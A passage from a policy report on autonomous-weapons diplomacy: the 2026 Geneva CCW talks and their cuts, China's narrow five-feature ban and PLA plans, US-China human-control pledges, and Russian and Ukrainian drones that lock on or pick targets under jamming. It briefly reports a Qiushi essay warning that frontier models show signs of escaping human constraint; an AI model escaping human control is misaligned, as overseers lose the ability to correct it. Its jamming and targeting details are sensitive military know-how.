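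The table traces the main provisions to the end of the talks. Its last column relies on the chair's presentation of the report to diplomats the following week and on the comparison in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

| Subject | Principles, 2019 | Chair's draft, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 | Adopted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
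| Human role | "Human-machine interaction" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control | "Control and human judgment" |
| Which law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Same | Same | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | Ethical perspectives guide the Group | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Kept | Removed |
| Design and development | Assess risks at these stages | Take the rules into account at these stages | Kept | Removed |
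| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Nothing | Nothing | Required | Removed |
| Making or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law | Consider the risk of proliferation | States "shall refrain" | Kept | Removed |

### The last two days

The final session ran from Monday 31 August to Friday 4 September. On Thursday morning the chair circulated a revised draft and explained his changes one by one (the full account is in the United Nations transcript). The largest was his decision to delete the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. He said some delegations couldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" would have weakened duties that states already have. Since no verb was acceptable to everyone, he suggested that the paragraph might return in negotiations on an actual instrument.

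Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss, but most delegations were ready to finish. South Korea, Canada and France could accept the text as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum substantive basis for moving forward and warned that diluting it further might cause the whole package to fail. The Russian delegate described it as a step in the right direction with a few points to fine-tune. The American delegate adopted Switzerland's three benchmarks and thought the text met two of them well. He said the remaining work was largely "a technical exercise" of making sure the text stated the law correctly.

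The chair then moved the paragraphs on human control into an informal meeting that evening, off the public record. He announced this openly and explained, sensibly, that delegations had to weigh the paragraphs together as a package.

The best-known account of what followed is the Washington Post's report of 26 September that American and Russian diplomats had rewritten the text intensively over the last 15 hours. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), which retells that report, says the two countries each brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up. One source described "a death of a thousand cuts". The Post relied on three anonymous sources, and neither foreign ministry answered its questions, though NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards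 from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) says the Post's reporters also reviewed documents.

The outline of this story is well supported. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported the late deletions for Reuters that Friday, while the talks were still going. The next week, Austria publicly complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations, which it did not name, had produced at the last minute. Human Rights Watch named the United States and Russia. Only the anonymous sources described the number of lawyers and the atmosphere in the room.

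The adopted report only partly supports the newspaper's list of cuts. Human Rights Watch confirms that predictability, reliability and ethics were removed, and lists several other cuts. The newspaper's third item, a requirement for human review before an attack on targets selected by AI, is harder to match. The nearest thing in the December text is the legal assessment by someone in the chain of command, which was never a check on every target. Human Rights Watch doesn't list this item among the cuts, and it credits the final report with affirming the need for human control and judgment. Perhaps the diplomats trimmed the clause on legal assessment and the newspaper's summary made it sound stronger than it was. Either way, this doesn't show that the Geneva talks had been about to require a person to approve each strike.

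### What the cuts changed

Suppose a drone that searches for tanks picks the right vehicle in 97 of 100 trials, and its engineers can't explain the other three. Under the July draft, a government would have struggled to call this weapon explainable, and probably to call its errors traceable. The adopted report still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A commander could meet that requirement by using the trial results to estimate that the drone will pick about three wrong vehicles per hundred attacks in similar terrain. But because nobody knows why it fails, that estimate might not hold in different terrain.

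The objection to the four words had some merit. The chair acknowledged that some delegations didn't regard them as agreed terms in humanitarian law, and a lawyer who wants a text to restate existing duties will resist anything that looks like a new one. Still, the objection was odd coming from Washington. The Washington Post noted that the deleted provisions resembled those of the Pentagon's own 2023 directive, which has demanding rules on testing and human judgment. The most natural explanation is that American officials objected more to having the provisions in an international text than to their content. They have preferred guidelines to treaties throughout, and the next deputy secretary can rewrite a requirement in a national directive.

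A smaller change was to the placement of the adjective "human". On 1 September Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement that Bonnie Docherty delivered to the meeting, urged delegates to link "human" to both "judgment" and "control". They didn't, and the chair and Türkiye's delegate both described the resulting standard as "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate". The standard keeps "control", the campaigners' term, but attaches "human" only to "judgment". "Human judgment" is the language of the American Directive 3000.09, while "control" on its own could include a software limit on where a drone may fly. The importance of word order is easy to overstate, and the measures under the standard still involve people. But delegations spent their last night on the wording, which suggests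 they thought it mattered.

The week also produced the most direct evidence of pressure in any case so far. Le Poidevin reports that Washington made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries, asking them to back its position on the draft, and that a senior diplomat thought the position had hardened over the previous six months. Another diplomat took the approaches as a sign that the Americans wanted a deal. Either way, the pressure was for weaker wording, the reverse of 2023, when Washington was recruiting governments to endorse its declaration. Alliance pressure can't explain why Russia wanted the same cuts, but both countries build these weapons and so had the same reason to avoid limits on them.

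### Türkiye's statement for the record

On Friday afternoon, with the last paragraphs still open, Türkiye's delegate asked for the floor. She praised the elements as a significant achievement and said that her country was ready to join the consensus. Then she explained what joining meant. The main points, from the United Nations transcript, were these:

- References to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", the usual abbreviation for international humanitarian law.
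- Nobody should read them as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.
- Where the report has "must", it reflects duties that a state already has, and only to the extent that the state has them.
- The limit on a machine's changing its own mission does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person authorised earlier, such as navigation and self-protection.
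- The Group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

She asked for the statement to go on the record and on the Convention's website, and the chair agreed.

Many treaty supporters could accept Türkiye's point that human control need not be constant and direct, since almost nobody in Geneva demands that, not even the Red Cross. But Türkiye went further, and part of its position is an escape clause.

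Türkiye reads the human-control paragraph as adding nothing to the law that already applied, so removing it from the report would not make any forbidden weapon permissible. On this reading, a drone that hunts tanks across a ten-kilometre square would be lawful or unlawful for the same reasons with or without the paragraph. Austria accepted the same paragraph in the hope of building a protocol on it. Both governments joined the consensus, but they disagree about whether the agreed text has any effect.

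Türkiye's reading is also fair. If control is needed only to ensure compliance with the law, a state can simply say that it complies. Russia, which would leave the forms of control to each state, comes close to doing this, and Türkiye takes the same reasoning further.

Because the report is not binding, Türkiye strictly had nothing to make a reservation against. But if someone argues in 2027 that all 128 parties have accepted a standard of human control, Türkiye can point to its statement in the transcript. The chair also used the record to guard against a later argument. Just before Türkiye spoke, he noted that the Group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system is capable of, and that the Group had considered but not adopted proposals to make the designer's purpose or the system's primary function decisive. Others can cite his remarks if a government later claims that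 its weapon falls outside the description because it was meant for something else.

### The Review Conference

The chair then stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its official end, and the Group adopted the report early on Saturday under Friday's date. The Dutch government called the result a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). The report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

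States disagreed mostly about the second recommendation, and they set out their positions when the conference's preparatory committee met a week after the adoption.

- **Russia** hoped for a new mandate under which the Group would "remain a forum for discussions", and saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.
- **The United States** favoured something closer to guidelines than a treaty, as Le Poidevin had reported, on the ground that humanitarian law already covers these weapons.
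- **Britain** wanted a mandate that could command broad support and preserve the consensus. Its delegate didn't mention a treaty.
- **Austria** asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and warned that another round of deliberation would not settle what the last week had left open.
- **China** expected a "mutually acceptable" mandate and did not say what it should contain.

France had reminded delegates on 3 September that their text was not a treaty, but said it contained the core of what a future instrument would need. France and Germany had both proposed international rules in 2022, so they were closer to Austria on substance than Britain was, with its careful language. Peru's ambassador had the job of reconciling these positions as chair of the committee on autonomous weapons.

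The conference opened on 16 November and was due to end that Friday, but it finished just before five on Saturday morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding treaty within a year, but they got a weaker mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the compromise as two years in which countries can suggest regulations that might be legally binding or optional, so talks will run until 2028.

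*You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) and the Guardian blame Russia for the failure, while JURIST and Løvold, cited earlier, also blame the United States. The accounts may differ only over who spoke up in the room. Under a consensus rule, a government can stay silent about a proposal it dislikes if it knows that another will object first, so a lack of American objections that night would be weak evidence of American policy.

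Diplomats told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process still worked. The Convention's history suggests why they set such a low bar. The CCW last agreed new limits on a weapon in 1996, when it revised its rules on mines. A 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions after wars.

The new mandate goes somewhat further than the old one. Since 2023 the Group's task had been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and now it has to produce an instrument. Russia accepted slightly more than the forum for discussions it had asked for, but it can still refuse every draft until 2028.

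### Does the text show convergence?

In September 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) concluded that over a decade of talks had yielded limited progress and that states were divided. A year later the same states adopted a text by consensus, but a consensus text is weak evidence that their positions had moved closer together.

Five hypothetical states each have a ceiling, the strictest text they would accept, on a scale from 0 to 5. The ceilings are 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4, so the strictest text that all five can adopt is a 1. If the last four states all move up to 5, the average ceiling rises from 3 to 4.2 and the standard deviation from 1.1 to 1.6. The group now favors stricter rules on average and is more divided, but the text is still a 1. If only the first state had moved, from 1 to 3, the text would have risen to a 3. A consensus text reflects the position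 of the most reluctant state, and almost any change among the other 127 would leave it the same.

The keen states, such as Austria, accept a text that weak because they would rather have it than no text. The reluctant states don't mind having none. In March 2026 Russia's delegate said that if the Group ran out of time to agree on recommendations, it would "really not be a tragedy". At the same meeting, Belgium warned against a "deleting through consensus spree" and proposed a report that would preserve the text without requiring every delegation to endorse every word. The chair instead put the elements in the report's conclusions, which every delegation had to approve, and the deletions Belgium had warned about followed.

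States can also use vague wording to reach agreement when some will accept only weak commitments. Türkiye can read "control and human judgment" as a 1 and Austria can read it as a 4, so both can accept the phrase without changing their positions.

Defenders of the process reply that agreeing on words is worthwhile even when states read them differently, because the words limit what a government can argue afterwards. There is evidence for this in the drafting. Once states have agreed on a phrase, it is much easier to get it accepted again. When delegations attacked a passage in September, the chair usually rewrote it in language they had already accepted. He took one paragraph from the Convention's preamble and brought another into line with the 2023 report. The principle that accountability cannot pass to machines, agreed in 2018, reappears almost unchanged in the December 2025 draft. NATO's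 drafters borrowed "human-machine interaction" from the 2019 principles.

The 2019 principles still stand and diplomats can cite them, but they did not stop the same group of states from agreeing to less in September 2026. Three of the elements dropped that month had counterparts in the principles: the reference to international law beyond humanitarian law, the place for ethics, and attention to design and development. Docherty had pointed out on 1 September that the wider legal wording matched earlier CCW documents, but four days later it was gone. The chair afterwards spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is arguably a little wider than humanitarian law, since human rights law still applies in wartime.

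The definition is the better evidence of convergence. The 2026 report is the Group's first to include an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon. The description is based on what a system can do, and Israel, Russia, the United States and China did not block it. Human Rights Watch disliked much of the rest of the report but considers the description a gain. Governments will now find it harder to claim that nobody knows what an autonomous weapon is. However, Türkiye put on record that the description is provisional, and the report leaves room to change it, so the states writing an instrument by 2028 could reopen it.

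## China: a ban in words, intelligent warfare in plans

China did not block the Geneva text, and for some years its position had sounded stricter than that of any other major military power. In April 2018 its delegation said it wanted to negotiate a new CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The other four permanent members of the UN Security Council rejected any negotiation of new law at the same meeting, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), the campaigners' account of the session. The campaign added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which then stood at 26.

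When campaigners asked what the ban would cover, the Chinese delegation said it would cover use, but not development or production. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese armed forces, pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day. Kania concluded that the diplomacy was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons.

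The two announcements are consistent. China's model is the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids states to use or transfer those weapons but leaves them free to build them. Drones are far more useful to armies than blinding lasers were, so a closer precedent is probably the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The major powers went on making those weapons for decades, and a state with a tested stockpile can quickly break its promise not to use it.

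### Five features, all required

China proposed a legal ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, meaning those that carry a lethal payload, operate without human intervention for their entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon must have all five features to fall under the ban. China's diplomats listed these features in a paper for the 2018 meeting, and China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeated the list almost unchanged.

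"Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, provided they remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with humanitarian law. States would regulate these weapons themselves.

Three drones from earlier cases show how the test works. The first is the Harpy, which China bought from Israel in the 1990s and which has no radio link to its crew after launch. The second is the tank-hunting drone after jamming has cut its link. The third is a drone that hunts soldiers by their appearance, with its link intact. The table uses the reading least favourable to the weapon, in which the choice of area and target type comes before the "task" begins.

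| Feature | Harpy | Tank hunter, link cut | Soldier hunter, link working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal payload | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention during the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can stop it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kills regardless of conditions and targets | No, only radars | No, one model of tank | No, only people who match the profile |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No | No |
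| Features present | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| "Unacceptable"? | No | No | No |
| Can people suspend it at any time? | No | No | Yes |

None of the three would be banned. The drone that hunts people comes closest to "acceptable", although the Red Cross wants to prohibit such weapons outright. The other two fit neither category, because they lack the features that would make them unacceptable but fail the condition for being acceptable.

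China's proposed ban covers only weapons with all five features, which is one of 32 possible combinations. The features include killing regardless of target, which humanitarian law already forbids. China wrote that the features "should include but not limited to" these five, and each addition would narrow the ban further because a weapon must have every feature to be covered.

China's definition can be read more charitably. *China's position on autonomous weapons* draws on an article in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, which found that the definition sets an extremely high threshold but that the Chinese delegates interviewed did not consider it narrow. China also invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so its diplomats may have meant the list as an opening position. Its rule for acceptable weapons is also strict if taken literally, because an army that must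 be able to suspend every drone at any time can't let one keep hunting after it loses its communications link. But China left each country to choose its measures according to its "own national situation", which is much the same freedom that Russia claims.

### How the position has moved

China has called for a ban intermittently. It supported a binding protocol in 2016, left it out of its written paper in April 2018, called for a ban in a spoken statement a few days later, and proposed one in writing in 2022. Its language on human control has been steadier. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) states that weapons "must be under human control", that governments must make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them, and that humans are always the final subject of responsibility.

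The ministry repeated most of this in its April 2025 submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), but dropped the clause on suspension and did not ask for a ban. In a paper for the CCW parties that November, China (2025) called the Convention the most appropriate forum and stressed consensus, but mentioned neither a ban nor human control. The paper deals largely with landmines and the Convention as a whole, so these omissions are weak evidence of a change. Still, a government keen on a ban had good reason to raise it a year before the Review Conference.

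China's acceptance of the Geneva definition in September 2026 is a firmer sign of movement. The definition includes the first two of China's five features and drops the other three, so it covers the Harpy, which China's own list excludes. The chair's draft had also made deactivation and the bar on self-rewritten missions separate measures, so a weapon could fall short by failing just one of them. China gave up little by agreeing, since the text is not binding, but it accepted a much broader description of the problem than its own.

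### What the armed forces plan

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expect AI to change war as deeply as engines and computer networks did. PLA writers describe a progression from mechanised to "informatised" to "intelligentised" warfare, in which armies compete on the quality of their algorithms and the speed of their decisions. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as approaching. In his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. In earlier research, Kania found that the PLA was working on swarms, electronic warfare systems that adapt to the enemy's signals, and software that supports commanders' decisions.

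Chinese military writers commonly use the formula that humans decide and machines act. How much human control this implies depends on which decision the human makes. The formula fits a general who orders a swarm to destroy the air defences around a port and leaves the machines to pick out each radar. It also fits an operator who approves each radar in turn. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" covers both cases too.

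Kania saw signs that the PLA was fairly comfortable with having a person on the loop, as a supervisor, instead of in it. She compared the diplomats' definition with the one in the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defined an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The tank hunter is plainly an AI weapon under the PLA's definition but not under the diplomats'. Kania acknowledged that the dictionary is old, and it defines a category without recommending or restricting anything.

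The PLA has no known public counterpart to the Pentagon's directive, so outsiders cannot tell which officer must approve an autonomous weapon, what tests it must pass, or whether any has been refused. The results of American reviews are also opaque, but the procedure is public.

### What China has shown

Chinese firms and the armed forces have displayed many uncrewed systems. In June 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together, a record at the time. In 2020 it showed a truck launching many loitering munitions from tubes. The parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater vehicles and armed ground robots.

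These displays show that the machines exist and that many swarm drones can fly together, but not that any of the machines chooses its own targets. A hundred drones can hold formation using software that can't recognize a tank, and seeing a vehicle on parade doesn't reveal how its targets are selected. The Harpy, which is decades old, remains the clearest case of an autonomous weapon in Chinese hands.

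Evidence on newer weapons is thinner. Mark Esper, then the American defence secretary, said in November 2019 that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous, including for lethal strikes. He was describing advertisements while arguing for American investment in AI. China's published defence budget is not detailed enough to separate autonomous weapons from remotely piloted ones, so it gives no figure to compare with the Pentagon's budget request for autonomy. China is very likely developing weapons that can select their own targets, and likely has some in service beyond the Harpy. Any estimate of how many there are, or whether the PLA would use them in that mode, would be a guess.

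### Nuclear weapons and the talks since

China and the United States have stated one restraint in the same words. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar pledge in 2022. In May 2024, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first intergovernmental talks on AI.

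China had declined that September to endorse the Seoul summit text, which contained much the same promise. It is unclear why China agreed two months later. A joint statement by two presidents treats China as an equal, whereas endorsing a summit text means signing a document that others have drafted. The Seoul text also included much else that China may have disliked.

The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning systems that would inform it. It would still be met if a president had only a few minutes to respond to a software warning of incoming missiles, because the president would still make the decision. The clause that Washington dropped from its declaration in 2023 was broader.

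Talks resumed under President Trump. The two governments agreed on 26 September 2026 to set up a formal AI dialogue, with the next session due in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

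Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, which would require a person behind every strike by the tank hunter. He also said no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A general could meet that condition by ordering an offensive and leaving the rest to drones, and armies are unlikely to start major operations without such an order anyway.

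The agreement also rests almost entirely on American accounts. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the commitment. On the Friday Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and a text issued by both sides there would mean much more than a television interview.

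### A warning in the party's journal

Beijing's public tone on AI risk shifted in the autumn of 2026. In early October, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Beijing had dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the challenges of governing AI signed Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint and that AI could come to threaten human survival.

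Just before that warning, Qing Yuan writes that states are deploying autonomous combat platforms at a growing pace, that intelligent command systems are shortening the time for decisions, and that a misjudgement by an algorithm could easily escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan adds that international law is poorly suited to restraining autonomous weapons and has gaps on who is responsible for war crimes. PLA writers count the shorter decision time as an advantage, whereas Qing Yuan treats it as a danger.

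According to a post by jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

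The proposed remedies are much milder than the diagnosis. *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) set them out on 27 November in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). According to the article, AI must always remain under human control, and states should hold a long-term dialogue on limits for autonomous weapons. But cooperation should start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. Governments should also be free to choose their own model of regulation. Because autonomous weapons are among the most sensitive subjects, this approach would leave them until near the end.

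### Do the two rivals copy each other?

If competition drives doctrine, the United States and China should match each other's weapons and loosen their rules together. Officials and scholars on both sides describe something like this. Washington justified both its Replicator drone programme and Trump's June 2026 memorandum partly by what its rivals were doing. In China, Fudan University's analysis of that memorandum, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), predicted that one country's faster military use of AI would press others to catch up. It added that each side knows little about how closely humans oversee the other's systems, and that the rewritten American rules may come with a classified annex. With so little information, each government will tend to assume that the other's oversight is weak.

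Copying is harder to show than pressure. A Chinese company flew 67 drones in November 2016, before the Pentagon announced in January 2017 that fighter jets had released a swarm of 103 small drones. The same company's flight of 119 came five months after that announcement and looks like a reply. But engineers in both countries had the same cheap sensors and processors and could have developed swarms separately, so Galton's problem arises again, with only two cases to compare.

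The two countries have copied even less of each other's language on human control. China has not adopted "appropriate levels of human judgment", and American diplomats still resist "human control" in international texts, apart from the nuclear sentence. China borrowed from the Geneva talks instead. "Human-machine interaction" was on the agenda there in April 2018, and China used the phrase in its paper for that meeting and again in its 2021 position paper. China adopted the two-tier approach in 2022, a year after the Red Cross proposed it.

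Ideas also travel through unofficial talks. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together experts from the two countries, and each team has written its own glossary of military AI terms. Brookings (2024) published the American one, which has since been expanded twice. It defines meaningful human control, a phrase American diplomats avoid, as requiring that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they know enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure the attack is lawful, and that the weapon be properly designed and tested for people trained to use it. Each side now has a better idea of what the other means, which is useful in a crisis, but by keeping separate glossaries they are managing their disagreement over terms as much as resolving it.

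China had already stopped asking for a ban in its 2025 papers before Trump ordered the rewrite of the American directive, so the dates also do not fit the idea that China loosened its position to match the United States. The Lima sentence fits competition theory better, because each side made its promise in return for the other's. It concerned a decision that neither leader wanted to delegate.

### Cheap words or a real interest

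Kania raised the possibility that China's position is a way of putting pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about killer robots. PLA doctrine treats law as a field of struggle, and this "legal warfare" aims partly to make an opponent's conduct look illegitimate. China's 2021 call for major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI also fits this reading, since its most obvious target was the United States, which was ahead.

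The five-feature ban would do little to limit American weapons, though, because it would cover no known American weapon, just as it would not cover the Harpy. Any gain for China was in reputation, since in 2018 it sided with the countries calling for a ban while the United States refused. But China has since passed up easier ways to improve its reputation. It abstained on three non-binding UN resolutions and has signed no summit text since The Hague, which suggests that reputation was not its main concern.

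The other explanation is that the PLA serves the Communist Party and its leaders prize centralised control. Kania doubted that commanders who hesitate to give their own officers much autonomy would give it to machines. She mentioned a Chinese chatbot that was taken offline by its operators after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Party. For Beijing, a weapon that might do something its commanders did not order is both a political and a military problem.

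This seems to better explain what China has asked for. Its texts discuss whether people can stop a machine, and whether it might develop beyond what they expected, far more than whether someone approves each target. Those worries reflect a leadership's fear of disobedience much more than concern for bystanders near a target, because a swarm that carries out Beijing's orders exactly is under party control even if no one looks at the individual targets. Central control could even favour autonomy, since software doesn't question orders as an officer might.

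In 2018, Kania thought the technology was too brittle to be worth unleashing, and that part of her argument has weakened as AI has improved. How Chinese drones behave under jamming would be a good test of the rest. If the PLA means what China wrote about suspension, its drones should break off or destroy themselves when they lose contact. If they keep hunting for targets, the PLA has always feared losing the fight more than losing control of its weapons.

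## Russia and Ukraine: human control under the pressure of war

Drones in Ukraine often lose contact with their operators, so keeping a person in control of each attack has a drawback there that armies at peace can mostly ignore. Russia and Ukraine both say people should keep control over autonomous weapons, but if reports from 2026 are right, both have tested drones that pick their own targets.

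### What the two governments have declared

Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces in 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion. In Geneva, Russian diplomats accept that human control matters but leave its forms to each state, and they consider existing humanitarian law sufficient. Russia voted against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and its delegate said the text sought to undermine what states had built under the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Russia's position places very few limits on its commanders, since it allows a drone to pick its own targets as long as Moscow considers the attack lawful.

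Russian officials have been more definite about wanting AI in weapons. Chatham House (2021) quoted Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, calling for AI in the weapons that will shape the future armed forces. In August 2022 the defence ministry announced a department for AI weapons, according to C4ISRNET's *Russian military to develop weapons using artificial intelligence* (2022). The Kremlin also plans to use AI widely in its armaments programme for 2027 to 2036, whose priorities include nuclear forces, air defence and electronic warfare, according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*.

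Ukraine's commitment is more specific. Its defence ministry bars fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) from UNITED24 Media, an outlet with government links. Yet the same article says that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. Its *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian law and policy do not define an autonomous weapon, and that Ukrainians often use the term for any uncrewed vehicle. The lack of a definition makes the ban on fully autonomous operation hard to enforce.

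Ukraine abstained on the 2024 UN resolution, according to Human Rights Watch, but not on those of 2023 and 2025. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Ukraine's official position is that it fields no weapon that selects and engages targets without human involvement.

### How jamming takes the operator out

The main weapon on both sides is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft that a pilot flies using live video from its camera. CSIS describes most of the steps below. The speeds are invented for illustration.

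1. *The link works.* The pilot finds a truck and steers into it. The signal can lag by two to three seconds, which already makes a moving truck hard to hit.
2. *The link fails near the target.* Russian units place small jammers beside valuable equipment, and these drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would enter a 300-metre bubble 15 seconds before impact. A truck moving at 10 metres a second would travel 150 metres in that time, so a drone that simply flew straight on would miss.
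3. *The machine holds the target.* The pilot marks the truck from a kilometre away, outside the bubble. Software then tracks the truck in the camera image and steers the drone into it without the link. The pilot's decision is about 50 seconds old at impact.
4. *The link fails earlier.* The defender brings stronger jammers that reach much farther, or a hill blocks the signal. Now the pilot loses the picture before finding anything to mark, so target-holding software has nothing to hold.
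5. *The machine finds the target.* A drone that is to attack anyway must search for something that matches a stored profile.

The third step is the marked-target case from the start of this report, and the fifth is the search case. Jamming pushes armies from one toward the other by making it harder to keep a person in the decision, but they can still choose to do so. Some pilots fly drones on a spool of fibre-optic wire, which jammers can't affect, though the wire limits the drone's range. The VGI-9 guidance system has a cruise mode that carries a drone through a jammed zone at a fixed height and speed, so that the pilot can take over again on the far side. A commander can also decide not to attack.

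The need to save manpower and avoid detection adds to the pressure from jamming. Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials interviewed by CSIS called replacing people on the battlefield an existential necessity. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that assigns a whole raid to one operator to save manpower. Even with a perfect link, an operator flying five bombers can give each one only about a fifth of their attention. Radio silence also helps drones avoid detection, because many detectors pick up radio signals. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) warned on 3 July 2026 that a new AI-guided version of Russia's Molniya attack drone might evade these detectors. A fibre-optic wire also keeps a drone silent, but it would not save manpower.

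### Lock-on in service

It is now ordinary for drone software to stay locked on a target that a person has marked. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a camera and computer module for drones for about $50 to $100. The pilot finds a truck and flips a switch, and the software flies the rest of the way. The VGI-9 system works similarly and can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million the country built that year.

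CSIS reports that guidance of this sort raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints, an army would need about seven drones per hit without the software and 1.3 with it, close to the eight or nine and the one or two that CSIS reports. The figures come from interviews, some of them with companies that sell the software, and a "hit" means landing within a reasonable radius, which may not destroy a tank. Even a gain half as large would explain why armies want the software.

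Other products reduce the pilot's role. A kit called ZIR detects targets by itself, locks on from a kilometre away and can operate on its own for up to three kilometres under heavy jamming. Its software can recognise tanks, artillery, infantry, civilian cars and minivans. Recognising a civilian car can help a drone avoid it or hit it, depending on the settings. An interviewee told Radio Svoboda (2026) that a pilot may not see the target, because the AI spots it from a kilometre away and steers the drone towards it.

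Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that having a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because AI's speed and authority push operators to defer to it. His objection is strong when a pilot approves a target that only the software can detect, but much weaker for The Fourth Law's switch, because the pilot finds the truck before the software does anything.

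### Selection by the machine

Evidence that drones have chosen their own targets comes mainly from three cases, all reported in the summer of 2026. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported the earliest. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which retells a New York Times investigation, describes another. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), an interview with Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, describes the third.

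| Place and date | Side | What people chose | What the drone chose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
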